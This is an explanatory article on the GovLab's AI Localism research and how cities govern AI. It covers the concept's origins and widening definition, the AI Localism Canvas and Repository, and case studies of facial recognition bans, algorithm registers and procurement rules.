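# The GovLab's AI Localism research on how cities govern artificial intelligence

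## What AI Localism means and where the idea came from

AI Localism refers to how cities and other local authorities govern artificial intelligence. For example, a city might forbid its police to use facial recognition, publish a list of the algorithms its departments run, or write conditions about AI into its contracts with software suppliers. Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane introduced the term in a short opinion article in February 2020. Both belonged to the Governance Lab (GovLab), a research group at New York University (NYU), which later built a classification of local measures, the AI Localism Canvas, and a public database of them, the AI Localism Repository. In December 2022, GovLab published a report on how cities govern AI.

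Verhulst co-founded the GovLab and still works there; in October 2026 it reported on a seminar he led. He also co-founded The Data Tank, a Brussels organization that works on the responsible reuse of data. When the article came out, Sloane's posts included a fellowship at the GovLab and an adjunct professorship at NYU, according to Project Syndicate's *Mona Sloane* page. She has since moved to the University of Virginia, according to the online entry for a later joint paper, *The AI Localism Canvas* (Verhulst, Young and Sloane, 2021).

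### The 2020 article

Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world, published Verhulst and Sloane's article on 7 February 2020. *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism* argues that most national AI strategies, China's above all, aim to win or keep a competitive advantage. It calls them "essentially business plans" meant to attract investment and make companies more competitive, and most also mention national security. Governments with this focus neglect writing rules, the article argues, and cities have begun to do it for them. Verhulst and Sloane name New York, Toronto, Dubai and Yokohama as "laboratories" for new kinds of governance. The experiments include bans on facial recognition, city spending on AI research and local technology industries, and data collaboratives, in which companies let others reuse their data for a public purpose.

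Verhulst and Sloane argue that cities can govern AI well because of their "immediacy and proximity". A city is small, so its officials can see what burdens a rule creates and whom it helps. They can fit the rule to local conditions, watch what happens and adjust. This argument rests on plausibility, since Verhulst and Sloane do not compare any city's results with any national government's. The post they recommend as a model for the rest of the world, New York City's Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, was only a few months old at the time.

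The Financial Express reprinted the full text as *Realising 'AI localism' potential*. It includes two cases in which residents did more than officials. In Brooklyn, the tenant association of the Atlantic Plaza Towers blocked a plan to replace the building's keys with facial recognition, with help from academics and nongovernmental organizations. In Toronto, a coalition of academic and civic groups pressed Sidewalk Labs, a company launched by Google's parent Alphabet, over its plan for sensors across the city.

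Verhulst and Sloane also see two risks in AI Localism. The tight networks that help a city act quickly can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator ends up serving the businesses it oversees, so they call for strict oversight. And if every city writes its own rules, the rules may be incompatible, so they also call for coordination and a shared way to pass on what each city has learned. Their planned database would serve this purpose.

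### Three older localisms

Verhulst and Sloane present AI Localism as one of three related terms. The broadest is New Localism, which the public-policy scholars Bruce Katz and Jeremy Nowak use for the shift of environmental, economic and social problem-solving from national governments to cities. AI Localism and the third term are narrower and concern technology, so an example of either is also an example of New Localism.

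Ira Rubinstein of NYU coined "privacy localism" for city rules that fill gaps in federal and state privacy law, especially on surveillance. *AI Localism in Practice*, a 2022 GovLab report by Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, cites San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by police and city agencies as an example. Broadband localism means a city's efforts to connect residents whom private internet companies serve badly or not at all. For example, the local government in Sandy, Oregon, set up SandyNet, which sells high-speed internet at low cost.

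These two precedents differ more than the shared word suggests. San Francisco regulated a technology, whereas Sandy began providing one because its residents lacked a service. A concept modeled on both leaves unclear whether a city governs AI only when it regulates AI or also when it uses it, and the GovLab's later work has this problem.

### The definition and how it widened

The article describes AI Localism without quite defining it. The GovLab's *Announcing AI Localism* (2020), which launched the project's website on 30 September 2020, defines it as actions "taken by local decision-makers" and meant "to address the use of AI within a city or community". The announcement adds that such action often arises from gaps in "incomplete state, national or global governance frameworks". At this stage, then, states are among the higher governments whose gaps cities fill.

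"Decision-makers" is also narrower than the article had been. Tenants who stop a landlord's cameras are local decision-makers only if the phrase includes anyone who affects a decision.

The scope of AI Localism then expanded to include regions and states. Verhulst, Young and Sloane wrote in 2021 of governance "at the subnational level" and of measures specific to "a city or region". In a September 2022 GovLab blog series, *What does AI Localism look like in action?* by Kalkar, Marcucci and colleagues replaced the 2020 wording, "a city or community", with "a city or regional state". It also listed the kinds of action involved: regulations, legislation, task forces, public committees and locally developed tools. The December 2022 report, which grew out of the series, returned to "a city or community" in its formal definition. Yet its summary describes the project as a study of AI governance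 at "state- and city-level", and its examples include laws from Colorado and Virginia.

The report also made a less visible change: it describes local decision-makers as addressing "the governance of AI", whereas the 2020 wording had them addressing its use. Read strictly, this should have narrowed the concept, since a city can use AI without considering how to govern it.

By September 2024, state governance was an established part of AI Localism. The GovLab's *Introducing the Updated AI Localism Repository* (2024) still refers to local decision-makers acting "in their communities", but describes a database of governance at the "state, city, or community level". In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) explicitly include "municipalities, states, and other sub-national jurisdictions". Although the definition's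 wording had barely changed in five years, "local" had come to mean anything smaller than a country.

### Describing local governance and recommending it

AI Localism refers to both the claim that local governments are governing AI and the claim that they should, because people close to a problem govern it better. A long list of ordinances is good evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second, since a council can pass a bad ordinance or a good one that nobody enforces.

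The GovLab's authors differ on whether AI Localism describes how cities govern AI or recommends that they do so. The 2020 article does both and ends with a call to strengthen AI Localism. Verhulst and Chwalisz, who wrote for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, openly recommend local governance. They write that technology "is often best governed close to the ground" and want public money for local and regional citizens' assemblies on AI. Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst (2025) are more careful in their handbook chapter, *AI Localism*. They present the idea as a descriptive framework and consider only at the end whether it could also be prescriptive.

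In the 2022 report, Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst warn that AI Localism is not necessarily "good governance" and that some local efforts have encroached on public freedoms. Their example is Sidewalk Labs, which planned to collect information about people in Toronto's Harbourfront Centre neighborhood through sensors and cameras to "optimize" the urban environment. Residents wanted to know who would have access to the data, and how and why it would be analyzed. The city, the company and residents met in several public forums but did not settle these questions. The project ended in May 2020, which the report attributes to a lack of transparency and trust and to the uncertainty of the pandemic.

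The 2020 article had presented this same Toronto project as a success. It argued that reform works when local groups take the lead, because the coalition had got Sidewalk Labs to accept six guidelines for "responsible artificial intelligence". Within three months of the article's publication, the project had ended.

Both accounts can be true. Residents organized, won a promise, remained unconvinced and saw the scheme collapse. On that reading, the residents look fairly good and the public bodies that invited the company in do not, which makes the case an odd one to use in promoting local government as such. The method also seems to warrant caution, because without a measure of success, the same case could be presented as encouragement in 2020 and as a warning in 2022.

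### Three cases at the edges

The GovLab's examples show what AI Localism includes more clearly than the definition does. Three of them fit badly, each for a different reason.

In a post of 30 September 2025 with "city-level approaches" in its title, The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) includes an Illinois state law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bans AI from providing therapy directly, making therapeutic decisions and drawing up treatment plans. It applies throughout the state, so its inclusion makes sense only if "local" means "below the national level".

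That reading is workable, but it weakens the case for proximity, which rested on "tightly defined geographic regions" where officials can see the tradeoffs. A state with more than twelve million people is not obviously such a region. The reading also makes the argument about gaps less clear. In the 2020 announcement, a missing state law was a reason for cities to act. If state laws also count as AI Localism, a finding that "local" governments are busy may really be about state legislatures, which have powers that no city has.

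The 2022 report lists Pipe Sleuth, a program of the District of Columbia's water utility, among its examples of accountability and oversight. The software goes through video from inside sewer pipes, finds and classifies defects, and completes an assessment of the pipe's condition (DC Water, 2019). Robots shoot the video, and the program looks for cracks, separated joints and similar faults, according to Route Fifty's *DC Water taps AI for sewer line assessments* (2020). Marcucci and colleagues call Pipe Sleuth a "treatment system" that provides information about wastewater, but it inspects pipes and does not treat wastewater.

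Pipe Sleuth, which inspects sewers, seems a sensible thing for a water utility to own. But the report's entry on it mentions no audit, no disclosure duty and no limit on what the utility may do with the program. It resembles SandyNet much more than San Francisco's ban, because a local body is using a technology to help provide a service. If that is enough, then every city that buys AI software is practicing AI Localism. The report's own wording, about addressing the governance of AI, would exclude Pipe Sleuth.

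Marcucci and colleagues describe Shenzhen as the first local government in China to regulate AI. The title of its rules, Regulations on the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence Industry of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone, suggests that they are meant to promote the industry as well as regulate it. The rules set up a framework for approving AI products and services, and they cover ethics and the oversight of data and large technology companies. They also offer incentives for public-private collaboration and encourage the use of AI in business and government.

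Verhulst and Sloane began their 2020 argument with the charge that national AI strategies were business plans. Shenzhen's regulation is partly a business plan too, but it still counts as AI Localism because the definition uses the word "address", which can mean encouraging AI as well as restraining it. That breadth is defensible, since governments often promote and regulate an industry in the same law. But a city's inclusion in the GovLab's collection doesn't show that the city has protected anyone.

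A stricter definition of AI Localism could cover only rules or procedures by which a municipality controls how it or others use AI. It would exclude Illinois and Pipe Sleuth and keep part of Shenzhen. The GovLab has preferred the looser definition, which suits a project meant to gather ideas for officials to borrow but works much less well for counting examples.

### The project since 2020

The September 2020 launch came with two projects. One, with NYU's Center for Responsible AI, was to produce an interactive repository and training modules. The other, with the Technical University of Munich and the University of Melbourne, was a comparative review of local AI in the COVID-19 pandemic. Cities were then using AI to trace patients' contacts, automate decisions and monitor people's movements, often with little time to think about ethics or rights. The Munich university's Institute for Ethics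 in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) hosted the project, and its page, *The Ethics and Practice of AI Localism at a Time of COVID-19*, lists Verhulst and Sloane among four principal investigators. The page now marks the work as finished, but the only research output it lists is the AI Localism Canvas, which is a general scheme for sorting local measures, not a review of what cities did in the pandemic.

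The GovLab's *LAUNCH* (2021) announced the repository on 8 June 2021. Verhulst, Sloane and Andrew Young of NYU published the canvas that September in a German journal, *Informationen zur Raumentwicklung*. Verhulst wrote the main publications after that with other colleagues. Sara Marcucci and Uma Kalkar, both research fellows at the GovLab, wrote the December 2022 report with him, and the three thank Sloane as one of its reviewers.

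During the British government's AI summit in late 2023, *AI Globalism and AI Localism* (Verhulst, 2023) discussed local governance alongside the global governance that such summits promote. The rebuilt repository followed on 13 September 2024, and the paper with Claudia Chwalisz and the handbook chapter came out in 2025. The latest output under the AI Localism name is the September 2025 post that includes the Illinois law. Over the following year, the GovLab's blog turned mostly to data stewardship, public engagement and training public servants, and by early November 2026 it had listed no further post on AI Localism.

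## The canvas and the repository

The canvas and the repository sort local measures under different sets of labels. In their four-page 2021 paper, Verhulst and colleagues offered the canvas to help officials and scholars "identify, categorize and assess" local AI governance. They thought both groups lacked the evidence and the framework to do this. Their overall goal was to "rapidly assess and iterate" new local measures and so protect residents' interests and rights. The canvas and the repository help users identify and categorize measures but do little to help assess them.

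### The seven categories

Marcucci and colleagues give each category a chapter in their 2022 report.

| Category | What it covers | An example from the 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and rights | Non-binding agreements on responsible use of AI | The Montréal Declaration, ten principles that the University of Montréal developed with 500 residents, experts and others |
| Laws and policies | Rules for government use of AI, or for AI in a particular sector | A ban on police use of facial recognition in Worcester, Massachusetts |
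| Procurement | How public bodies acquire AI from private vendors | Amsterdam's contract terms, under which suppliers must explain how their algorithms work |
| Engagement | Ways to involve the public in decisions about AI | A request for residents' views on a "smart city" plan in Kowloon East, Hong Kong |
| Accountability and oversight | Ways to make people answer for the effects of AI systems | A New York City task force that reviewed city agencies' algorithms |
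| Transparency | Information about the AI that agencies acquire and use | An inventory of algorithms that Antibes, France, has kept since 2016 |
| Literacy | Education about AI for residents and officials | Boston's "Robot Block Party", with 12 robots and more than 4,500 participants |

The 2022 report attributes the same seven categories to the original canvas. The abstract of the 2021 paper doesn't list them, so the evidence that they stayed the same comes from the GovLab's later publications. Some definitions did change. In September 2022, Kalkar and colleagues defined procurement as "mandates around the use of AI in employment and hiring practices". By December it meant the purchase of AI by public bodies, the usual sense of the word. New York's rules on automated hiring tools would fit only the September definition.

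The report also applies its categories unevenly. It lists Baltimore's restrictions on facial recognition under procurement, San Francisco's ban under laws and policies, and the one in Portland, Oregon, under transparency. Santa Cruz appears twice, under accountability and under laws and policies. An official drafting a ban who read only the chapter on laws would miss Portland, whose rules also cover private organizations.

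### The repository's labels and size

*Introducing the AI Localism Repository* (2021) reports that the GovLab first sorted the repository's entries by region, type of innovation, mechanism of governance and sector. The 2024 rebuild kept the sector and mechanism categories and defined four mechanisms. The GovLab describes principles as flexible guidelines that give direction, and policies as clear directives, usually laws or regulations. It describes processes as the steps for carrying out a policy, and procurement as the systems that monitor how public bodies acquire AI.

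The rebuilt repository also has ten "focus" labels for the values that a measure serves, such as privacy or transparency. These labels and the four mechanisms cover most of the canvas, but not literacy. The GovLab still uses the canvas categories, and in September 2025 it grouped five new entries by them. It filed a series of events in Manchester that teach residents about AI under literacy.

The repository held over 100 cases in December 2022, and Verhulst and Chwalisz counted 153 in January 2025. Two GovLab posts later that year presented ten additions between them but gave no new total. These totals depend partly on how hard GovLab staff look and on what outsiders submit, so they are a poor guide to how common such measures are. A collection of examples also leaves out cities where measures are missing or poorly developed. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), a comparison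 of federal, state and city uses of AI, finds that this is true in many cities of audit processes, registers of high-risk systems and formal means of appeal.

### Berkeley's ordinance in both schemes

The City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Use and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) fits several categories at once. It covers license plate readers, body cameras, gunshot detectors and other tools for collecting information about identifiable people. Before the city acquires such a tool, seeks a grant for it, uses it for a new purpose or agrees to share its data, the ordinance requires four steps:

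1. The city manager publishes a report on how the tool works, what it costs, how it might affect civil liberties and what alternatives the city considered.
2. The city manager also writes a legally enforceable policy on who may use the data, for what purposes and how long the city may keep it.
3. The Police Review Commission has 30 days to support the policy, object or suggest changes. Its objection can't block the proposal.
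4. The city council votes. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties as far as possible, and that no feasible alternative would do a similar job with less impact on rights.

In an emergency the city may use a tool first and notify the council within 30 days. Every November the city manager must report on each tool's costs, effectiveness, complaints, data breaches and any violations of its policy. Residents can ask a court to stop a violation, but only after giving the city 90 days to fix it. The City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* (2019) added a ban on the city's use of face recognition, with exceptions that include unrequested evidence from a criminal investigation.

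The 2022 report lists the ordinance under procurement, since it controls what the city may acquire. It would also fit under laws, oversight and transparency, because it is a law that provides for oversight through annual reports and the courts and makes the reports and contracts public. It might fit under engagement too, where the report puts very similar laws in 18 American towns, which leaves principles and literacy as the only categories that clearly don't fit.

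Three of the repository's four mechanisms apply to the ordinance, which is a policy, sets out a process and governs procurement. The table applies the GovLab's definitions of the focus labels to the ordinance's text.

| Focus label | What a measure must include | Does Berkeley's ordinance fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A way to assess how a tool performs | Yes, through the annual report |
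| AI ethics | An instruction to follow ethical values when using AI | Partly, through the council's duty to weigh civil rights |
| Consent | A way to get people's consent before using their data | No |
| Explainability | An instruction to describe the system in clear language | No; the city must describe the tool, but not in plain language |
| Participation and engagement | Public feedback on design, use or audit | Partly, through the commission's review |
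| Privacy | A way to protect personal data | Yes, through limits on access, sharing and storage |
| Procurement | A system for obtaining and auditing tools | Yes |
| Responsibility | An instruction to design and use AI with good intentions | Partly, for the same reason as AI ethics |
| Standardization | A way to bring a tool up to a set standard | No |
| Transparency | A way to share information about the system | Yes |

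Some of these labels overlap. Almost any measure that counts as "AI ethics" would probably also count as "responsibility", and procurement is both a mechanism and a focus.

Still, an official in another city could learn from the labels that a council can control surveillance through its power over purchases, and that one law can combine this with privacy rules and public reporting. The official could then copy the text. But the official would not learn from the labels that neither ordinance mentions artificial intelligence. Berkeley's rules depend on what information a tool collects, so they cover an ordinary body camera but probably not software that ranks applicants for public housing.

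The official would also not learn how the law has worked. In November 2025 the City of Berkeley (2025) published a letter to its police oversight board about license plate readers from the company Flock Safety. The writer understood that the police had found non-compliant use of the readers' data in July 2025. The police then asked the council to approve fixed cameras from the same company, without mentioning the problem in their submission under the ordinance. If that account is right, the council lacked information directly relevant to its decision.

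The council has also used its power to refuse. In 2026 the police wanted a larger package, and the City of Berkeley (2026) listed drones and community video streams among the items that needed approval under the ordinance. In May the council kept the license plate readers for another year but put off the drones and fixed cameras, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). The council extended the contract by five votes to four, Local News Matters (2026) reported. The video streams and some investigative software went to a council committee, which the City of Berkeley (2026) gave a deadline of 22 October. A city considering a similar ordinance would want to know that Berkeley's has given elected officials a real choice, though perhaps on incomplete information.

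### What it would take to assess a measure

The GovLab's 2021 and 2024 announcements don't describe a field for whether a city enforces a measure, has repealed it or has achieved anything with it. The accountability label comes closest, but it records only whether a measure provides for an assessment, not what any assessment found. Berkeley's ordinance requires annual reports that cover violations, costs and effectiveness. Where cities publish such reports, the GovLab could use them to add outcomes to its entries.

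The GovLab acknowledged this weakness in *How to stop our cities from being turned into AI jungles* (2022), which first appeared in The Conversation. The article says "we still lack a systematic method to assess" the effectiveness of local measures, or even the need for them. The December 2022 report repeats most of that article but omits this admission. The COVID-19 project that produced the canvas had also set out, in the IEAI's words, to "determine characteristics of success". That would have required a definition of success, which the seven categories don't provide.

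Without such a definition, a count of activity can be mistaken for a result. In August 2025, The GovLab featured New York City's AI Action Plan, which includes a steering committee, written AI principles and staff training. The city reported that within a year it had "started or completed" 31 of the plan's 37 actions. That figure doesn't show how many were finished. Even a finished action may change little, since a city can train its staff without making its decisions about residents fairer or more accurate.

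The categories also don't show whether a measure encourages or restricts AI use. Detroit now adds a sentence to its requests for bids, about 300 a year, encouraging contractors to use AI responsibly, though doing so won't affect their scores. The GovLab's September 2025 post lists this under procurement, the same category as Berkeley's restrictions, which make some AI harder to buy.

### The 2022 report's method and errors

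Outside reviewers commented on early versions of the 2022 report. In each chapter, Marcucci and colleagues define a category, argue that it matters and list examples, usually with links. They don't say how they chose the examples or whether they checked that each measure was still in force. This approach is reasonable for a primer, as they call the report, but it can't support their statement that cities and states act at a "more impactful level" than national governments, because they don't compare impacts.

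At least one entry gives the wrong city and presents a proposal as a law in force. The report places the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act in Seattle, Washington, and states that it "has placed bans" on companies that use algorithms to discriminate. But the report's link leads to a page about a bill that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., had introduced. The entry also describes duties for insurers that seem to belong to the Colorado insurance law in the entry above it.

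The entry on Rotterdam is doubtful too, and it is weak evidence that transparency rules kept a faulty system away from residents. Marcucci and colleagues write that a city program found biased training data in an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, and that the city has not cleared it "for official use", which suggests that Rotterdam caught the problem in time. But they also write that citizens could not easily understand how algorithms "played a role in assessing them", which implies that the city had been using algorithms on real people. The entry links to an article by the Dutch broadcaster NOS with a headline about the risk of biased outcomes from the use of algorithms.

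### The ten lessons

The report ends with ten lessons for policymakers. Governments should start from clear principles, involve the public to earn its trust, and teach people enough about AI to take part. They should use local expertise, find new ways to be transparent, create new forms of oversight, and set limits through binding laws. They should use their purchasing power to encourage responsible AI, form data collaboratives, and make governance part of their AI strategy.

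Most of these lessons are sensible, and some need little proof. People who don't know what an algorithm does, for example, will struggle to comment on one. But the report supports each lesson mainly by naming one or more places or organizations that have done something similar, which shows only that the advice is feasible. Showing that it works would require following the same places over time or comparing them with others that did nothing. A few examples also don't fit their lesson. For local expertise, the report cites a Europe-wide research network and a website with live traffic information for Newcastle.

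The report's better evidence comes from cases where something went wrong. In Buenos Aires, legislators required the managers of a facial recognition system to give information to a legislative committee and the ombudsman. Campaigners still objected to the private contracting and to how little the city disclosed about the data, and the program stopped in early 2022. In Toronto, several public forums failed to win residents' trust in Sidewalk Labs. Both cases suggest a more specific lesson than any of the report's ten: formal oversight or consultation is not enough when people can't find out what will happen to their data.

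The lesson on binding laws is that principles are "only as good as they are implemented or enforced". Its example is New York City's biometrics law, which requires businesses to post notices when they collect data such as face scans and forbids them to sell it. The report does not cover whether anyone has enforced these duties.

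## What happened to the bans, registers and purchasing rules

The local measures that writers on AI Localism cite most often are bans on facial recognition, public registers of algorithms, and conditions cities attach to the technology they buy. Several of these measures are now at least five years old, long enough for officials to have worked around them, weakened them or let them lapse.

### Facial recognition bans

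In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban exempts the airport and the port, according to Biometric Update. It doesn't apply to businesses or individuals, and it lets the police use footage from private cameras.

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition for its own bureaus and, from January 2021, for private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. A supermarket that scans customers' faces to spot known shoplifters would break Portland's rules but not San Francisco's.

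| | San Francisco | Portland, Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | City departments | City bureaus, and private businesses in places open to the public |
| Main exemptions | The airport and port; built-in features that nobody uses; results that a department did not ask for | For businesses: uses that another law requires, unlocking one's own phone or work device, and face detection in social media apps |
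| How people enforce it | Anyone who finds a violation may sue if the city does not correct it within 30 days of a warning | A person whom a business harms may sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |

San Francisco's exemptions account for ordinary products, such as phones, that now come with facial recognition built in. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department may own such a product if it needs the other functions for essential work, can't delete the facial recognition feature and doesn't use that feature. Officials must put their reasons in writing before they buy the product, and the department must certify every year that it has complied. A department that receives a facial recognition result by accident does not break the law if it did not request the result and records the event in its annual report.

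After a report accused San Francisco police of asking neighboring forces to search facial recognition databases for them, the police admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The exemption for unrequested results suggests that the law forbids such requests. But the law's main clause refers to facial recognition on "City-issued" software and devices, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a search on another force's computer.

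If six is the full number, the ban probably stopped most searches. Secure Justice, a nonprofit that sued the city in 2024, believes the problem is wider. Its lawsuit lists 42 instances in which police allegedly failed to give the notice the surveillance law requires, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). Secure Justice also alleges that the police outsourced facial recognition to the Daly City police and a regional intelligence center, that the nonprofit had documents confirming this in 2021, and that the city did not fix the problems after a warning.

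Private lawsuits matter here because the city attorney represents the police department and the district attorney works with it. In October 2025 Matt Dorsey, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature), introduced a bill to leave enforcement to those two officials. He argued that the existing provision encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". 48 Hills, which opposed the bill, replied that surveillance cases made up a tiny part of the $70 million the city has paid since 2010 to settle suits against its police.

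San Francisco's voters had already loosened the wider surveillance law in March 2024, when they approved Proposition E. Until then the police, like other departments, needed the board to approve a policy before they acquired a new surveillance tool. They may now use a tool for up to a year before they submit a policy, and may keep using it after that unless the board votes to disapprove the policy.

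The police used this rule for GPS tags that they fire at vehicles as an alternative to chasing them. They started a pilot in October 2024, and the board gave final approval in April 2026 by nine votes to one, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026). A city technology committee had reviewed the policy at a public hearing and recommended it a month before the pilot. But by the time the supervisors voted, the police had had the tags for almost 18 months, and a refusal would have meant taking them away.

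The ban on facial recognition stayed in the code after Proposition E. It applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the surveillance chapter, so the one-year rule does not appear to weaken it. The checks around the ban may weaken, however, because in July 2026 the board voted 7–4 for an ordinance that would have the city audit its surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, Mission Local (2026) reported. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent reports were crucial to civil liberties.

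The change was easy to miss in a 362-page ordinance. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list surveillance audits 41st among more than a hundred reporting requirements. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant passages in the city's laws, and one supervisor told colleagues that she had relied on Anthropic's Claude to understand the proposal. San Francisco's ban depends partly on departments reporting their own conduct, so a longer gap between audits could let a workaround continue for years before anyone outside the department notices.

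But San Francisco also tightened the privacy rules for its license plate cameras in 2026, while keeping the cameras, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026). The cameras come from Flock Safety, whose cameras divided Berkeley's council.

New Orleans and Baltimore gave up more of their bans. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council allowed the police to use it again to investigate violent crimes. Baltimore's 2021 ban covered private businesses and residents as well as most city agencies, but not the police, who were then under state control. The ban was set to expire at the end of 2022, and the council let it lapse. Marcucci and colleagues included it in their report that December without mentioning the expiry date. Portland, Oregon's ban has no expiry date, so the council would have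 to vote to end it.

Marcucci and colleagues describe how Portland, Maine's ban on facial surveillance by its police led to a bill to limit police use across the state, which the state's House of Representatives voted for. The bill was weaker than the city's ban because it allowed searches in investigations of serious crimes such as murder if the police had probable cause, but it would have covered many more police forces.

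### Algorithm registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. A typical entry briefly describes a system and gives a contact at the city. It also covers the data the system uses, how it processes them, what the city does to prevent discrimination, how staff oversee the system, and the risks the city has identified. A resident who gets a parking fine after a camera car drives past could use such an entry to find out how the system works and whom to ask about it.

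The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an editorial letter less than a month after their launch. He thought AI's bad reputation was keeping society from using it well, and that registers could help by "normalizing AI as just another public utility". He also thought they would create a culture in which people could watch AI services and so "determine" how those services behave.

*Dutch Comfort*, a reply by Cath and Jansen (2021), treats this normalizing as the main danger. At the time, Helsinki's register had five entries, mainly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's three were a parking control system, a program that sends complaints about public spaces to the right department, and an algorithm that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally renting a home to tourists. Neither register covered law enforcement or welfare, where algorithms have often discriminated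 against people. Cath and Jansen argue that residents who see mostly harmless examples may come to accept the technology in general, while the city avoids debate about the more dangerous uses of AI.

They also describe omissions from individual entries. Amsterdam's entry on parking covered the city's own scanning cars but not those that private companies drove through the same streets. Its entry on a crowd-monitoring experiment left out police trials of facial recognition at the same locations. In 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's home page without a clear explanation. One of them, for a system meant to enforce social distancing during the pandemic, remained elsewhere on the site.

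Some of this criticism is unfair to cities. Amsterdam can't make the national tax office publish its algorithms, but Cath and Jansen's most serious example is the scandal in which that office wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Welfare is different because Dutch cities run part of it, as Rotterdam's fraud algorithm shows. If a city's voluntary register lists no welfare algorithms, an outsider can't tell whether the city has none or has chosen not to list them.

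Floridi wrote before anyone could measure what the registers did, as did Cath and Jansen. Cath and Jansen call the registers a "laudable first step" and consider it too early to judge their benefits. Their more basic objection is that even a complete register, by describing systems a city already uses, can draw attention away from whether the city should use AI for the task at all. That seems true of registers, but it is a weak reason not to have one, since people who want to stop a system first need to know that it exists.

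The count of eight entries is also from the registers' first year. Later, in December 2022, the Dutch government opened a national register that takes entries from cities as well.

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires each agency to disclose every year any machine learning or predictive analytics tools that make decisions affecting the public or help staff make them. Eleven agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, and 19 agencies reported 86 for 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

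Gaps in the list are more informative than gaps in Amsterdam's because the law requires agencies to include every qualifying tool. Agencies still have to decide which tools qualify. A simple points formula that ranks housing applicants might not count as machine learning or predictive analytics, although it could affect people just as much.

The number of reported tools nearly tripled in three years. Agencies may have adopted more AI, become better at reporting what they already had, or both, but the totals alone don't show which. The totals also don't show whether any agency changed or dropped a tool because it had to disclose it, which would be the best evidence that disclosure gives the public some control.

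### Purchasing rules

Amsterdam's standard contract terms for algorithms, published in 2020, also require suppliers to disclose information. A supplier must describe the choices and assumptions behind its system, be able to explain to a resident how the system reached a particular result, and give the city access to technical details, such as the code and data, when it needs to audit the system. Separating these requirements lets a company protect trade secrets from the public without withholding them from an auditor.

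Sloane and several co-authors published a primer on AI and procurement in 2021, separately from her work with Verhulst. They argue that public bodies urgently need to revise their purchasing processes because AI systems can harm the people they serve, and they wrote the primer to help organizations begin. Marcucci and colleagues link to it in their chapter on procurement. As an example of what can go wrong without such rules, they describe a Texas school board that bought an algorithm to evaluate teachers. The company's method was a trade secret, so the teachers had no way to challenge the results.

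Contract terms only help if the city negotiates a contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that cities often acquire AI without negotiating one. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, mostly in technology departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked how each employee's city would buy an AI system, and compared the answers with the city's purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five could not develop their own.

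In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, companies submit proposals, a committee scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. This gives officials several chances to ask about accuracy or bias. The employees described other routes that skip some or all of these steps:

- **Small purchases.** Staff can often buy a cheap subscription with a city payment card, or sign up for a free service, without telling the technology department.
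- **Donations.** Companies, foundations and universities sometimes give cities AI systems. The study cites Palantir's gift of predictive policing software to New Orleans.
- **Shared contracts.** A city can adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

Suppliers also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract, and some refuse to let the city turn them off.

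These routes save cities the time of holding a full competition for every $20 subscription, and one procurement director explained that price limits are meant to direct attention to the riskiest purchases. But an AI tool's price is a poor guide to its risk. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool without proper consent for its data collection, which could have exposed residents' information to the supplier.

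Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities "most often" acquire AI outside the formal process. This is plausibly common, but the interviews can't show how common because the researchers did not count purchases. They found their first participants through professional contacts, who then introduced others, and they acknowledge that the sample leans toward large cities. Smaller cities may well have less control over such purchases, since the employees interviewed from those cities were less likely to know about the available guidance.

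Even in formal purchases, cities did not always get the information they asked for. Suppliers refused to share accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on city data. Some employees received technical figures but didn't know what counted as a good result. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the supplier. Other cities regretted their contract terms when problems appeared later, because a city usually has to sign before it can try a system that the supplier keeps behind a paywall.

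The study also found evidence that local rules can change decisions. In one city that required an AI review before any purchase, a supplier called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", and the director in charge refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers found similar problems but lacked the authority to stop the purchase. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews, and one of them ran its review through a central purchasing system that staff were confident would catch any AI tool. The main advantage of a review over a contract term like Amsterdam's is that it can also cover free and cheap products.

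City employees spoke much more positively about AI for policing and "smart city" projects in cities without surveillance or privacy policies than in cities with them. Surveillance laws like Berkeley's may also influence officials, but cities whose officials already worry about surveillance are probably more likely to pass them.

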